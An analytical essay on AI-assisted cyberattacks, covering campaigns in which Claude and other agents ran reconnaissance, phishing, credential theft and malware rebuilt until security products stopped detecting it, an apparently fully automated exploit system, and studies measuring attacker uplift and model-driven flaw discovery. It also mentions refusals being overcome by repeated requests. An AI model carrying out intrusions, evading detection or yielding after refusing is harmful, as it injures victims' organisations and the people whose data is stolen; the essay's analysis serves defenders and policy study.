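GTG-1002's operators could leave Claude to work for hours between approvals. Klein told the Wall Street Journal that the human was involved only at "a few critical chokepoints", according to The Verge Today. In his examples, the operator told Claude to continue or stop, and also checked its work by asking whether it was sure about a result that looked wrong.

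Other companies have since observed similar behavior. TrendAI's *APT Activity Roundup 2026* (2026), which covers the first half of the year, describes a case in which an AI agent carried out reconnaissance and lateral movement on its own. In October, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) advised defenders on resisting highly automated intrusions because attackers had recently used agent frameworks in real attacks. These reports are good evidence that agents can do what Anthropic described, though they don't confirm what happened in the GTG-1002 campaign.

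### Workflows that people maintain

The human was less directly involved in each attack in a Russian espionage campaign that Anthropic calls GTG-20006. Anthropic identified more than 20 targeted organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, including ministries, embassies, defence companies and think tanks. It considers its attribution consistent with public reports linking the hackers to Midnight Blizzard, a well-known Russian espionage group.

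The hackers built workflows, which are reusable sets of instructions for AI agents. In the phishing workflow, agents researched and registered web addresses, set up servers, sent deceptive emails and watched for victims. A human stepped in mainly to refine the instructions.

In another workflow, agents checked whether security products detected the group's malware. If one did, the agents kept changing, rebuilding and retesting the malware until nothing flagged it. Defenders have traditionally slowed spies down by publishing ways to recognise their tools, which forces the spies to spend time on new ones. Anthropic argues that this kind of workflow could, "at least in theory", reverse that advantage, but it doesn't report how often the rebuilt malware succeeded against a real victim.

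Claude's autonomy varied within the campaign, so a single label would not describe all of it. Claude also ran commands on victims' systems, collected passwords and moved through networks "under the actor's direction", which sounds much more like GTG-2002. Autonomy also varied in the Hunan group's work. The group had 13 agents collecting public military and government material on a schedule, while its members took a hands-on part in intrusions against Chinese victims.

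### Six hours after the first break-in

On 8 September 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group published a case in which a criminal stole thousands of passwords and other credentials in less than six hours. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), the attacker first broke into an organisation's cloud systems, then built a group of agents from an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of instructions. The agents followed prepared playbooks to scan for targets and collect credentials. They also fixed problems and changed their internet addresses without an operator.

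The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) notes that the credentials belonged to third parties. They were therefore victims too, along with the organisation whose systems the attacker had entered. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, warned that criminals would be drawn to attacks "that are faster than we can respond to".

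Google's six-hour figure covers planning, building and running the theft, but Infosecurity Magazine reports that it counts only the time after the first compromise. It therefore leaves out the time it took to get into the cloud systems, and possibly the time it took to write the playbooks. It also includes the work of a human, who chose the goal and assembled the agents. A skilled criminal with good conventional scripts might have been fast too. The agents also solved problems by themselves during the run, which is better evidence of autonomy than their speed, because a script normally stops at a problem its author did not foresee.

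### An attack with no operator

In November 2026, Google's analysts said they believed they had found an attack in which no human took part at any stage (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). Google named the system behind it "exploit_agent". Its agents continually compare widely used software before and after its makers fix a flaw. They infer the flaw from the difference, write an exploit and automatically run it against systems whose owners have not yet installed the fix. Data on the attackers' server suggested that the targets were French media, entertainment and education websites.

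The AI in this system writes the exploit, so the system can attack new flaws without its owner's help. A worm also spreads without an operator, but it carries an exploit that a person wrote.

Google's public statements about the human role are hard to reconcile. Mancini reports that the company places current attacks at "Stage 5" of a scale, where AI carries out several stages of an attack but at least one human operator is still involved. Stage 5 may describe the general threat, with the unattended attack as an exception, or Google may be counting the person who sets the system up. Somebody clearly set it up, since a configuration file contained instructions on where to enter the keys for the AI services.

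Google's evidence is also limited because code on a server shows what a system can do unattended, but not whether somebody was watching and could have intervened. Anthropic's logs do not have this limit. Google's claim that no human was needed is therefore better supported than its claim that no human took part. Still, only a year earlier, Anthropic had described Claude's false results as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Attackers seem to have overcome that obstacle for at least one kind of attack, on websites with known flaws.

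### What "80 to 90 percent" can mean

Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work in GTG-1002, based on the pace of the operation, the number of requests and patterns of activity. It put the human contribution at 10 to 20% of "total effort". The two figures add up to 100%, but the first covers only tactical work and the second covers all work. Anthropic also did not define a unit for either figure, and measuring time, actions or decisions would give very different percentages.

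The human share of the time is the easiest to calculate, because Anthropic gave ranges for two examples. In the exploitation example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. The human share is lowest if the operator took the shortest time and Claude the longest, which gives 2 / (2 + 240), or 0.8%, and highest in the opposite case, which gives 10 / (10 + 60), or 14.3%. In the data extraction example, Claude took two to six hours and the operator 5 to 20 minutes, so the human share ranges from 5 / (5 + 360), or 1.4%, to 20 / (20 + 120), or 14.3%.

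The human share of time was therefore about 1 to 14%, and Claude's about 86 to 99%. The midpoints of the time ranges give a human share of 4% for exploitation and 5% for extraction, well below the 10 to 20% that Anthropic estimated for the campaign. For the human share to reach 10% in the exploitation example, the operator would have to take the full ten minutes and Claude no more than 90 minutes. Anthropic's estimate therefore probably includes human work outside these examples, such as choosing targets, or measures something other than time.

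The examples may also understate the human work. The attackers had to check everything Claude reported, and it is hard to check four hours of its work in two minutes. Either software did much of the checking, or people did some of it outside the minutes that Anthropic counted. Neither example includes the work of building the framework. But if several copies of Claude worked at the same time, each hour would include several hours of AI work, and the human share would be even smaller than the examples suggest.

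A count of actions gives Claude an even larger share. If Claude made 5,000 requests during an intrusion and the operator gave 50 instructions, Claude would have taken 99% of the actions. For its share to fall to between 80 and 90%, the operator would have had to take roughly 550 to 1,250 actions, which doesn't fit Anthropic's description of an operator who mostly approved the next stage. Counts like these give a trivial request to list files the same weight as an order to attack a ministry.

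Anthropic estimated that each campaign involved four to six critical decisions, and humans made all of them. If those are the only decisions that matter, Claude's share of the consequential decisions could be close to zero.

But that count leaves out decisions Claude made during the attack. Claude chose which flaws to investigate and ranked stolen material by its value to an intelligence service. An operator with 5 to 20 minutes to review several hours of data extraction would have relied heavily on that ranking, and might never have seen an important file that Claude put at the bottom. Operators can therefore formally approve a step without really controlling it, and nobody can measure how much control they had without seeing their exchanges with Claude.

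The "80 to 90 percent" figure is best read as an investigator's rough but plausible judgment of Claude's share of the technical work. It does not mean that Claude made that share of the important choices, or that the attack would have been 80 to 90 percent as successful without people.

Different measures can also rank the same operations differently. GTG-1002 ranks above GTG-2002 on time because its operators could leave Claude to work for hours. GTG-2002 may rank higher on consequential decisions, because Anthropic credited Claude with deciding which data to steal in that extortion case, whereas GTG-1002's operators made the final choice themselves. The table compares the cases as far as the public accounts allow.

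| Case | Human time during the attack | Technical steps | Consequential decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROMPTSTEAL | Little or none while the program collects files | The model writes commands and the program runs them | The attackers made them in advance |
| GTG-2002 | Probably high, since a human directed the work | Claude did many of them | Shared, with Claude helping to choose data and set ransoms |
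| GTG-1002 | About 1 to 14% in two examples | Claude did most of them | Humans approved the main ones, often on the basis of Claude's summaries |
| GTG-20006 | Low for phishing and rebuilding malware, higher in some break-ins | Agents did most of them | Humans set the targets and designed the workflows |
| Six-hour credential theft | Unknown, but agents solved problems unattended | Agents did most of them after the first break-in | A human chose the goal and assembled the agents |
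| exploit_agent | None needed once the system is running, according to Google | Agents did all of them | Humans designed the system, which then acts without approval |

The time a human spends on an attack is useful for estimating how many attacks one person can supervise. An operator who spends six minutes on every two and a half hours of Claude's work could, in theory, run about 25 intrusions at once. The decisions left to the human are more useful for judging what would happen if that person disappeared. GTG-1002's attacks would have stopped at the next step that needed human approval, while exploit_agent would continue until somebody shut it down or it lost access to a model.

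### Whether more autonomy means more danger

An AI's autonomy in an attack might indicate how dangerous it is. Skilled hackers are scarce, so an AI that does their work should let attackers succeed against more targets and do more damage. Anthropic draws a related conclusion from its study of banned accounts. It argues that high-risk attackers now differ from low-risk ones in orchestration, or how they coordinate the AI's work, and no longer in technical skill. However, this result partly follows from the study's risk score, which counts the model's contribution to the harm.

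The inference also depends on the AI's work being good enough to use. An agent can work all night without a break and still produce false results. If it reports 100 stolen passwords and only 30 work, somebody has to find the 30, and adding a hundred more agents only creates more results to check. The attacker is then limited by a shortage of people who can check the AI's work rather than a shortage of hackers. This was a reasonable objection to the more alarmed readings of the GTG-1002 report.

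But many of these checks take little effort. A program can try all 100 passwords in seconds and see which ones open an account. The attackers in Anthropic's 2026 cases used such checks. Criminals suspected of belonging to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and threatening to publish it, tested stolen credentials before using or selling them. GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal group, had a workflow that retested every reported break-in and kept only those that gave working access. The Russian spies' agents could run their malware past security products to see whether they still recognised it. In all these cases, the agent can be wrong most of the time, as long as a test catches the errors and another attempt takes almost no effort.

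Quick tests work less well for other questions, such as whether information is valuable. Claude sometimes presented public information to GTG-1002 as an important discovery. A login test can't catch that mistake, because the information is real but worthless. Someone who knows the subject has to read it, or the attacker has to trust another model's assessment. So a criminal who wants working passwords can hand over much more of the checking to AI than a spy who wants to understand a government's plans.

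Failed attempts can also hurt the attacker because they leave traces, and Otto notes that the automated tools Google found gave up stealth for speed. After the makers of the programming language PHP repaired two flaws in October 2026, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, and most did not work. Failure hardly matters to a criminal trying thousands of websites, who can move on to another site when one blocks an attempt. But a spy who has spent months getting into a particular ministry may lose all that work through one clumsy command.

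High autonomy is therefore most dangerous where targets are plentiful, success is easy to test and the attacker doesn't mind being noticed. Mass credential theft fits this description well. Mancini quotes Hultquist making a similar point about the autonomous attacks of November 2026, which he said use no "groundbreaking methods" but exploit unrepaired problems with greater speed and scale. For 2025, Mandiant, Google's incident response unit, still attributed the vast majority of successful intrusions to ordinary human and systemic failures and did not consider breaches that year the direct result of AI. This suggests that many of the openings already existed. It does not show that autonomy is harmless, because an agent can exploit failures it did not cause.

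Persistence helps less when an attacker needs one particular target. GTG-50020 wanted access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. The group found a method that worked against one AI company, adapted it and attacked about 30 others in roughly four days, using keys stolen from victims. Anthropic reports that the group tried more than a dozen routes to the unreleased model and that all of them failed.

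## What attackers gain from the models

An AI can do most of the work in an attack and still add little to the result. If Alder Freight's intruder is an experienced hacker with good scripts, an agent might copy the customer database in an afternoon instead of a day, but Alder loses the same records either way. A beginner who asks a chatbot one question could gain much more if the answer gets them past a step where they would have given up. Estimating uplift therefore means comparing what the attacker did with the model to what they could have done with the next best option, such as free hacking tools, a hired accomplice or another company's model.

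Each attack happens only once, so nobody can directly observe how it would have gone without AI, and many published figures instead measure how often attackers use AI. Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026) gives IBM's estimate that attackers used AI in one in four data breaches over the past year, up 56% on the 2025 figures. The estimate does not separate breaches that AI made possible from those in which it only corrected the spelling in emails.

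In its September 2026 report, Anthropic defines uplift as how much more harm attackers caused with AI than they would have without it. This comparison is useful to a government that wants to know whether AI has made hacking worse. It is less useful to a developer that wants to know what its own model adds, because a hacker who loses access to Claude can switch to another model. The same model can therefore have high uplift compared with no AI and almost none compared with the other models available.

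### Speed, scale, depth and skill

Anthropic looks for uplift in the speed, scale and depth of an attack. One suspected ShinyHunters criminal took about three hours to go from a single stolen developer's key to full control of a victim's cloud systems. Such speed helps if the victim would otherwise have noticed and reacted in time, but an attacker gains nothing by finishing in three hours instead of three days if the company takes a month to notice anything.

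Scale is the number of victims an attacker can handle. Another suspected member of the group broke into a software provider and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. The attacker also collected login tokens for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

Depth is how far an attacker gets into a target and how much they do with what they find. Stolen files are of little use to a spy who lacks the time or expertise to analyse them. The Russian spies of GTG-20006, who used Claude at every stage of their operations, stole the development software for a drone's vision system. They spent several days taking the system apart and worked out its design, its suppliers and the details of an unannounced product.

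An attacker gains skill when the model lets them do something they could not have done before, however long they took. This gain matters most to the dispute over how dangerous models are because it changes who can attack, while the other gains mostly let existing attackers do more. The same model may help a novice finish an attack they would have abandoned and save an expert a day on one they would have finished anyway.

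### Why a worse success rate can mean more harm

A simple estimate of harm multiplies three numbers:

expected harm = attempts × chance of success × average loss per success

Uplift is the expected harm with the model minus the expected harm without it. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses a fuller version that splits attempts into the number of attackers and the number of attacks each makes in a year.

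In the following invented example, a criminal gang causes an average loss of $200,000 with each successful break-in.

| What the gang uses | Attempts per month | Chance of success | Expected successes | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10 | 15% | 1.5 | $300,000 |
| Next best model | 25 | 12% | 3.0 | $600,000 |
| The model in question | 30 | 13% | 3.9 | $780,000 |

With the model, the gang succeeds in a slightly smaller share of its break-in attempts than it did without AI, perhaps because the agent makes mistakes. But its expected successes rise from 1.5 to 3.9 because it makes more attempts, so the harm more than doubles even though the gang has learned no new technique. The success rate would have to fall to 5% before the extra attempts stopped adding to the harm. The uplift is $480,000 compared with no AI, but only $180,000 compared with the next best model.

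The table keeps the loss per break-in constant, which may exaggerate the uplift. Anthropic expects cheaper attacks to make "previously marginal targets" worth attacking, and those targets may have less to lose. If the gang fills its 30 attempts with smaller companies and the average loss drops to $100,000, the expected loss is $390,000, only $90,000 more than without AI despite more than twice as many victims.

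The chance of success also depends on completing every step of an attack. An intruder who gets into Alder's network but never finds the database has stolen nothing. Murray and colleagues treat each step as necessary and multiply the chances of completing each one, given that the attacker has completed the one before. An attack with four easy steps, each with a 90% chance of success, and one hard step with a 20% chance succeeds 13% of the time. A model that makes all four easy steps certain raises this to 20%, while a model that only doubles the chance on the hard step raises it to 26%. A tool that helps with most steps can therefore raise the chance of success less than one that helps with the step where attackers usually fail.

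Murray and colleagues applied their method to nine kinds of attack, using AI systems' scores on two hacking benchmarks to estimate AI's effect on each factor. They estimated that the AI of autumn 2025 increased the expected harm in seven of the nine. The exceptions were espionage by the most capable states and ransomware against large enterprises, where the estimates suggested that AI might mislead or hinder attackers. Neither the number of attacks nor their quality accounted for most of the increase across all scenarios.

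These estimates are weak evidence about the size of uplift, and Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative. Most of the numbers came from language models acting as experts. For one ransomware scenario, nine human specialists also gave estimates, and the increase in risk they predicted was sometimes more than ten times what the models predicted. The specialists disagreed most about quantities such as the number of attackers. The result in the invented example above depends heavily on those quantities, so even with a good formula, much of the dispute will stay open until somebody measures them.

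### What 832 banned accounts asked for

Anthropic's study of banned accounts shows in some detail what attackers wanted from a model. Guru and colleagues summarised the activity of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026 and that left enough detail to classify. They matched that activity to the techniques in MITRE's catalogue, which produced 13,873 observations.

Most of these people wanted Claude's help with preparation. They used 574 of the 832 accounts (69%) to develop capabilities, nearly always malicious software, and about 65% to disguise files or code. They used only 54 accounts (6.5%) for lateral movement inside a victim's network. Attackers also have some of their best alternatives to AI for preparation, because criminals already sell and share malicious software. The typical user in the study may therefore have gained convenience more than a new ability.

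The study's risk score, which runs from 0 to 100, adds together ratings for the attacker, for Claude's part in the harm they asked for, and for the damage they did or could have done. Traditional risk formulas multiply their factors, so an attack with no chance of success counts as no risk. Guru and colleagues chose addition so that the score would flag a hacker who has built working malware but has no known victim yet. That is a sensible way to decide which accounts to investigate, but as they acknowledge, it means the score does not predict whether an attack will succeed, so rising scores cannot be used to measure rising harm.

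The share of banned accounts with medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Anthropic reads this as evidence that AI is helping attackers carry out more sophisticated operations more easily. But the two halves contain different accounts, so the increase does not show that individual hackers improved. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may have contributed to the increase. If Anthropic got better at finding serious attackers, their share of banned accounts would rise even with no change among hackers as a whole.

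The scoring also makes the result harder to interpret, because Anthropic gives some of its highest weights to activities inside a victim's network, such as lateral movement and extracting passwords. When more users ask for help with these activities, the average score rises more or less automatically. Still, between the two halves of the year, the use of Claude to find accounts inside networks rose by 8.9%, while its use for phishing fell by 8.6%. If detection did not cause this shift, it suggests that attackers were moving from preparation to live operations, where other help is harder to find.

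Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. Anthropic takes the small gap as a sign that AI now performs technical tasks for untrained people. This is plausible, but the study has no comparable figures from before language models, so the gap may always have been small. The figures also count techniques for which attackers used Claude, so a beginner could be counted as using 16 techniques without getting any of them to work against a real company.

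### Old methods at higher speed

The American telecommunications company Verizon concludes in its annual review of data breaches that AI's main effect is "currently operational: automating and scaling techniques defenders already know how to detect" (quoted in Insurance Journal, 2026). This is one of the clearest statements of the view that AI gives attackers modest uplift. But it does not independently confirm Anthropic's study, because Anthropic supplied Verizon with 11 months of the data that Guru and colleagues later extended to a year.

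The finding is also somewhat old. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) says that the review uses data from 2025, before the latest advances in AI. The same announcement warns that attackers are using AI to exploit known flaws within hours, which previously took them months. The methods may be familiar, but a company that waits a week to repair a flaw could now be attacked before the repair is made.

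Familiar techniques also keep working because defenders are slow to fix known weaknesses. Verizon's review found that organisations took almost eight months to resolve half of their weak passwords and misconfigured permissions, according to a blog post by jcmunera (2026).

OpenAI's 2025 threat reports support the modest view with evidence from a different company's users. In its October findings, OpenAI (2025) said that attackers "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster" and did not gain novel offensive capability from its models. In one case, OpenAI could see the requests made by Chinese-speaking hackers whose activity overlapped with that of the group Volexity had studied from the outside.

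The hackers described in OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) wanted phishing emails in Chinese, English and Japanese, and help with debugging and modifying their tools. They adjusted the tone and regional vocabulary of their emails but left implausible contact details in the signatures. They discussed details of encryption but protected their own traffic with a simple, fixed key. OpenAI concluded that the models helped them write fluently in other languages, do routine programming faster and correct failures more quickly.

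OpenAI tests for a novel capability by asking whether an attacker could have got the same help from public resources. It found no evidence that a Russian-speaking malware developer got help that "multiple publicly available resources" could not have provided. Unlike a count of AI users, this test at least compares AI with the next best means. But it covers only what attackers could have learned, not how long they would have needed. Alder's intruder, for example, could learn Japanese from public resources, but probably not in time for Thursday's phishing campaign. The test also leaves out whether attackers would have persevered without AI.

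OpenAI and Anthropic may also have reached different conclusions because they were watching different products. In the October 2025 cases, hackers mostly asked ChatGPT for text and pieces of code, which they then used elsewhere. OpenAI noted that the malware developer had not used its models to run any tools, and that OpenAI could not verify what happened outside its service. In most of Anthropic's 2026 cases, an agent carried out or coordinated the attack itself. A company that mostly sees requests for help with code has less chance to see a large effect on a live intrusion.

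### Experiments with and without AI

A randomised trial can compare people who have AI models with people who don't, which threat reports do not do. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, commissioned such a trial from the research organisation RAND. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on the trial, which recruited 157 people and gave half of them access to leading AI models. Between September 2025 and January 2026, the participants worked on simulated attacks, each a chain of tasks such as finding a flaw and exploiting it.

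The researchers mostly found no statistically significant increase in how often people completed whole attacks when they used AI. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with technical backgrounds. Nearly everybody failed the harder attacks, with or without AI. Novices benefited most on the first questions, so the researchers called this help "onboarding", meaning that the models gave people enough basic knowledge or motivation to get started.

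These results are compatible with a fairly large effect. With about 78 people in each group, if around half completed a task, chance could easily produce a difference of up to about 16 percentage points. The trial also divided participants by skill, which adds uncertainty. It could rule out an enormous effect on the easiest attack, but not a smaller one that would still matter to a criminal gang. The models' safeguards also reduced the measured uplift. Half of the people with AI access encountered refusals, and 40% of those needed at least three follow-up requests.

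The models in the trial were also soon outdated. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code on the same challenges, using Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. Claude Code solved each challenge in under an hour, and all of them together cost less than $20. The prompts contained no meaningful hacking knowledge, and the human did little except deal with programs that had stopped responding. People in the original trial, who had eight hours and the help of chatbots, almost never completed the harder challenges.

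A novice using a chatbot has to understand its advice, carry it out and describe what went wrong, and can fail at any of these steps. An agent does them itself, so the person's lack of skill matters much less. This probably explains part of the improvement, and it is a stronger reason to expect a gain in skill than anything in the original trial.

However, the follow-up did not recruit new novices, so it does not measure how many would install the agent and use it successfully. At least one model's task was also easier because it built on progress another model had left on the target system. Nobody defended the targets, whereas at a real company an alarm might go off or an administrator might disconnect the machine. Sperisen and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume that unskilled people can exploit many unpatched systems now or very soon. Their results support this, but do not show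 that unskilled people can do the same to a company with a competent security team watching its network.

A hacking competition called NeuroGrid offers some evidence about how much AI helps experts. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* compares 120 teams using AI agents with 958 human teams that had 72 hours to attempt 36 challenges. Overall, the AI-assisted teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of the human teams. Among the top 5%, the ratio fell to 1.69, and the best human team solved more challenges than the best AI-assisted team. The top AI-assisted teams were several times faster than their human rivals, although AI-assisted teams overall were slightly slower than human teams.

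This fits the idea that AI makes weaker hackers more capable and saves stronger ones time. But the teams were not randomly assigned. People who can connect an AI agent to hacking tools may already be better than the average entrant, which would make the AI's effect look larger than it is, especially among weaker teams.

### Six hundred firewalls

Amazon's cloud computing division, AWS, reported a case in which AI mostly increased the scale of the attack (*AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale*, 2026). Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking criminal or small group broke into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries. These firewalls control the traffic between an organisation's network and the internet. The attacker got in through control pages that were open to the internet and had weak passwords and no second login check, and did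 not exploit any flaw in the firewalls.

The evidence is unusually good because the attacker stored AI-generated attack plans, victims' data and the tools' source code on a publicly accessible server. AWS could therefore study the attacker's own files, including notes on failures, without relying on a model developer's logs. The notes show that the attacker used at least two commercial AI services to plan attacks and write tools, and once gave one of them the full layout of a victim's network and asked for a plan to get further in.

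AWS rates the attacker's skill as low to medium. The AI produced technically accurate commands, but the attacker struggled when a network differed from the plan and could not fix failed attacks. Attempts to exploit anything but the simplest openings mostly failed because the victims had patched the flaw or blocked access to it. The attacker described one victim's important systems as "well-protected". When defences were good, the attacker moved on to an easier target.

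AWS believes that an operation of this size would previously have needed a much larger and more skilled team. This is convincing for the tools, which were numerous enough to suggest a team of developers, but less so for the initial break-ins. Hackers have long used ordinary programs to try common passwords on thousands of machines, and TechCentral.ie notes that internet-accessible FortiGate firewalls were already a frequent target. A fair comparison would be with a low-skilled criminal using those older programs, who might also have broken into hundreds of firewalls.

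AI probably helped this attacker most after the first login. The attacker got into the internal networks of several organisations, stole complete password databases and went after backup systems, which criminals often do before a ransomware attack. An unskilled person with only a password-guessing program would have found these steps much harder. AI seems to have increased the number of attempts and the damage from a successful attack on a weak target, but it apparently did little to improve the chance of success against a strong one.

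### One hacktivist and 42 targets

A lone attacker in Anthropic's 2026 cases got considerably further. In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist (someone who hacks for a political cause), whom Anthropic calls GTG-50029, attacked European political parties, media organisations, think tanks and their software suppliers. The hacktivist broke into at least 14 of the 42 organisations that Anthropic tracked as targets.

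The hacktivist stole 12 to 26 gigabytes of databases, including records of party members and donors, a mailbox of 15,000 messages, and student applications with data about minors. About 140,000 records came from one campaign management service, and some of them revealed people's political opinions. The hacktivist then combined stolen material with tens of millions of entries from earlier leaks and built a search service on the dark web, where anyone could look up supporters of the targeted political movement by name.

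These attacks required several kinds of expertise. The hacktivist used Claude to help write and test an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a program that runs many websites, and used the exploit against at least four victims. The hacktivist also hid ways back into a victim's website and tampered with its backups so that restoring them would reinfect the site. Building the search service was also a substantial programming project. Some people could do all this without AI, but few have all these skills and the time to use them on 42 targets.

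This makes GTG-50029 the best evidence among the public cases that attackers gain skill from AI. The FortiGate attacker gave up when the standard approach failed, while the hacktivist developed a new approach and continued with several others. The hacktivist also ran a group of agents that scouted targets, reviewed code and checked findings from different models, whereas AWS says the FortiGate attacker mainly used AI to plan and write tools.

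Still, Anthropic does not report what the hacktivist could do before using Claude, though it presents the case as an example of AI turning "low-level" hacktivists into advanced attackers. The word "hacktivist" describes a motive, not ability. The attacker could have been a professional programmer, in which case Claude might have saved months of work without teaching any essential skill. The hacktivist's tool for finding exposed access keys was custom-built, which suggests either some competence or a lot of help, and the report does not make clear which.

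The success rate is also hard to interpret. The hacktivist succeeded against 14 of 42 targets, compared with only a handful of confirmed successes out of about 30 for GTG-1002, but small political organisations may have much weaker defences than the technology companies and government agencies that GTG-1002 targeted. Anthropic published internet addresses and other traces from the hacktivist's campaign, so victims can check parts of this account in a way they cannot for GTG-1002.

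### Modest and large readings

People who call the uplift modest and people who call it large agree on many of the facts. Anthropic, which argues for a large effect, writes that none of the operations in its 2026 report depended on an entirely novel technique. OpenAI and Verizon, whose findings support the modest reading, agree that AI makes attackers faster. Much of the disagreement is about whether "uplift" means new methods or more harm. Here it means more harm, so the absence of new methods is poor evidence that the effect is small, as the invented gang more than doubled its successes without new methods.

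The view that attackers gain only modestly from the models is better supported when the target has good defences. The FortiGate attacker failed against such defences, and RAND's later experiment had no active defenders. This view also fits the many banned accounts whose users had Claude write malware they might have bought or copied. But most of the evidence for it is from 2025. The randomised trial used chatbots that RAND's own researchers found outdated by April 2026, and Verizon's data predates the latest models.

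The view that attackers gain a lot fits the 2026 cases better, especially those where one person handled dozens of targets. But Anthropic, which argues for this view, also chose the cases. A collection of notable operations leaves out hackers who used an agent and got nowhere, so it cannot show how much a typical attacker gains. Anthropic also has not compared its attackers with similar people who had no AI. The case for large gains in speed and scale against poorly defended targets is still strong, because the FortiGate evidence does not depend on Anthropic. A large gain in skill is also likely now that agents can carry out whole attacks, but nobody has yet measured it with real novices against defended networks.

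Another argument for the modest reading is that attackers have substitutes, some of which are ordinary tools. The suspected spies of GTG-1002 had to build their own framework in 2025, but by 2026 the hacktivist and the criminals of GTG-50020 could use publicly available ones. An attacker who uses a public framework doesn't need the skill to build one, but still needs a model to make the decisions.

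Attackers no longer have to get that model from a company that can ban them. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that leading ones performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. In AISI's simulated network attack, a full-length run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, an estimated $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and about $1 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model got less far. Safeguards hardly interfered with the tests. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, but it complied when asked again.

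An attacker who loses a Claude account could therefore switch to a cheaper model that is some months behind. As in the invented table, the uplift from any single closed model is then smaller than a comparison with no AI would suggest. This doesn't reduce AI's total contribution, since the substitute is also an AI. If anything, easy substitution lets more attackers get most of the benefit, including those a developer would have banned.

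Criminals' behaviour suggests that they still gain something extra from the newest models. They steal keys to Claude from paying customers, although the keys also give them free computing power and make their activity look like somebody else's. Those benefits explain less well why GTG-50020 tried hard to reach a model that Anthropic had not released. A few months' lead over open-weight models may also matter more at some times than at others. In April 2026, AISI recorded some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen, from Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It cautioned that its estimate of the gap did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat those jumps.

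## Finding unknown software flaws, for attack and for defence

Most of the attackers described so far relied on weaknesses that a careful company can fix. A model that finds zero-days might also help attackers against well-defended targets like those that stopped the FortiGate attacker. The same model could help the software's maker find the flaws first.

### Four steps from a flaw to damage

Suppose somebody reads the code of the program that Alder Freight uses to schedule its lorries and finds a flaw that nobody had noticed. To take advantage of it, they need an exploit, but many flaws can't be exploited because other protections get in the way or the flaw only makes the program crash. An attacker with a working exploit still has to use it on a company that runs the unrepaired program. Even then, the company suffers serious damage only if the intruder reaches something valuable, such as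 its customer database.

A model that is good at one of these steps may not be good at the next, but news accounts often treat them as one, so thousands of discovered flaws can sound like thousands of break-ins. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave two Anthropic models flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs web pages' code. Opus 4.6, which had found the flaws, turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, did so 181 times.

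Even Mythos Preview often failed to exploit the flaws it found. It found flaws in the core of the Linux operating system that an attacker could trigger from another machine, but after several thousand scans it had not managed to exploit any of them, because Linux has several layers of protection. It did better with flaws that give more power to someone who already has an account on the machine, and in nearly a dozen cases it gained complete control by combining two to four of them.

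### How a model searches

Carlini and colleagues put a program and its source code on an isolated computer and gave Claude Code a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where it might fail and ran the program to test the guess. If the test failed, it revised the guess or tried another. It then either wrote a report with a demonstration of the flaw or stated that it had found nothing.

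To avoid finding the same flaw hundreds of times, the researchers gave each copy of the model a different file, starting with those the model had rated most likely to contain a flaw. Another copy then checked whether each report was real and important. A thousand runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and found several dozen problems. One was a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash machines remotely. The run that found it cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

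Testing is essential because models sometimes report flaws that don't exist. For errors in how a program uses memory, an existing tool detects the forbidden access with almost no false reports. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, confirmed all 112 flaws that Anthropic found with Opus 4.6 and reported to it.

Older automated tools also look for memory errors. A fuzzer feeds a program millions of random inputs and watches for crashes, while scanners search the program's code for patterns known to be dangerous. Both struggle with logic errors, where the program runs smoothly but does something its designers never intended. Suppose Alder's customer portal asks for a password and then a code from the customer's phone. A programmer once let requests from the warehouse skip the phone code, and the portal accepts any request labelled "warehouse". A thief who adds that label can skip the phone code too,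 and nothing crashes. A model can notice the error because it can work out from the source code what the login page is for and see that the exception defeats that purpose.

Google Threat Intelligence Group observes that leading models still have trouble with the complicated permission systems of large companies. Carlini and colleagues write that no tool can confirm a logic error as reliably as a memory error, so people have to do more of the checking for logic errors.

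### From Big Sleep to Mythos Preview

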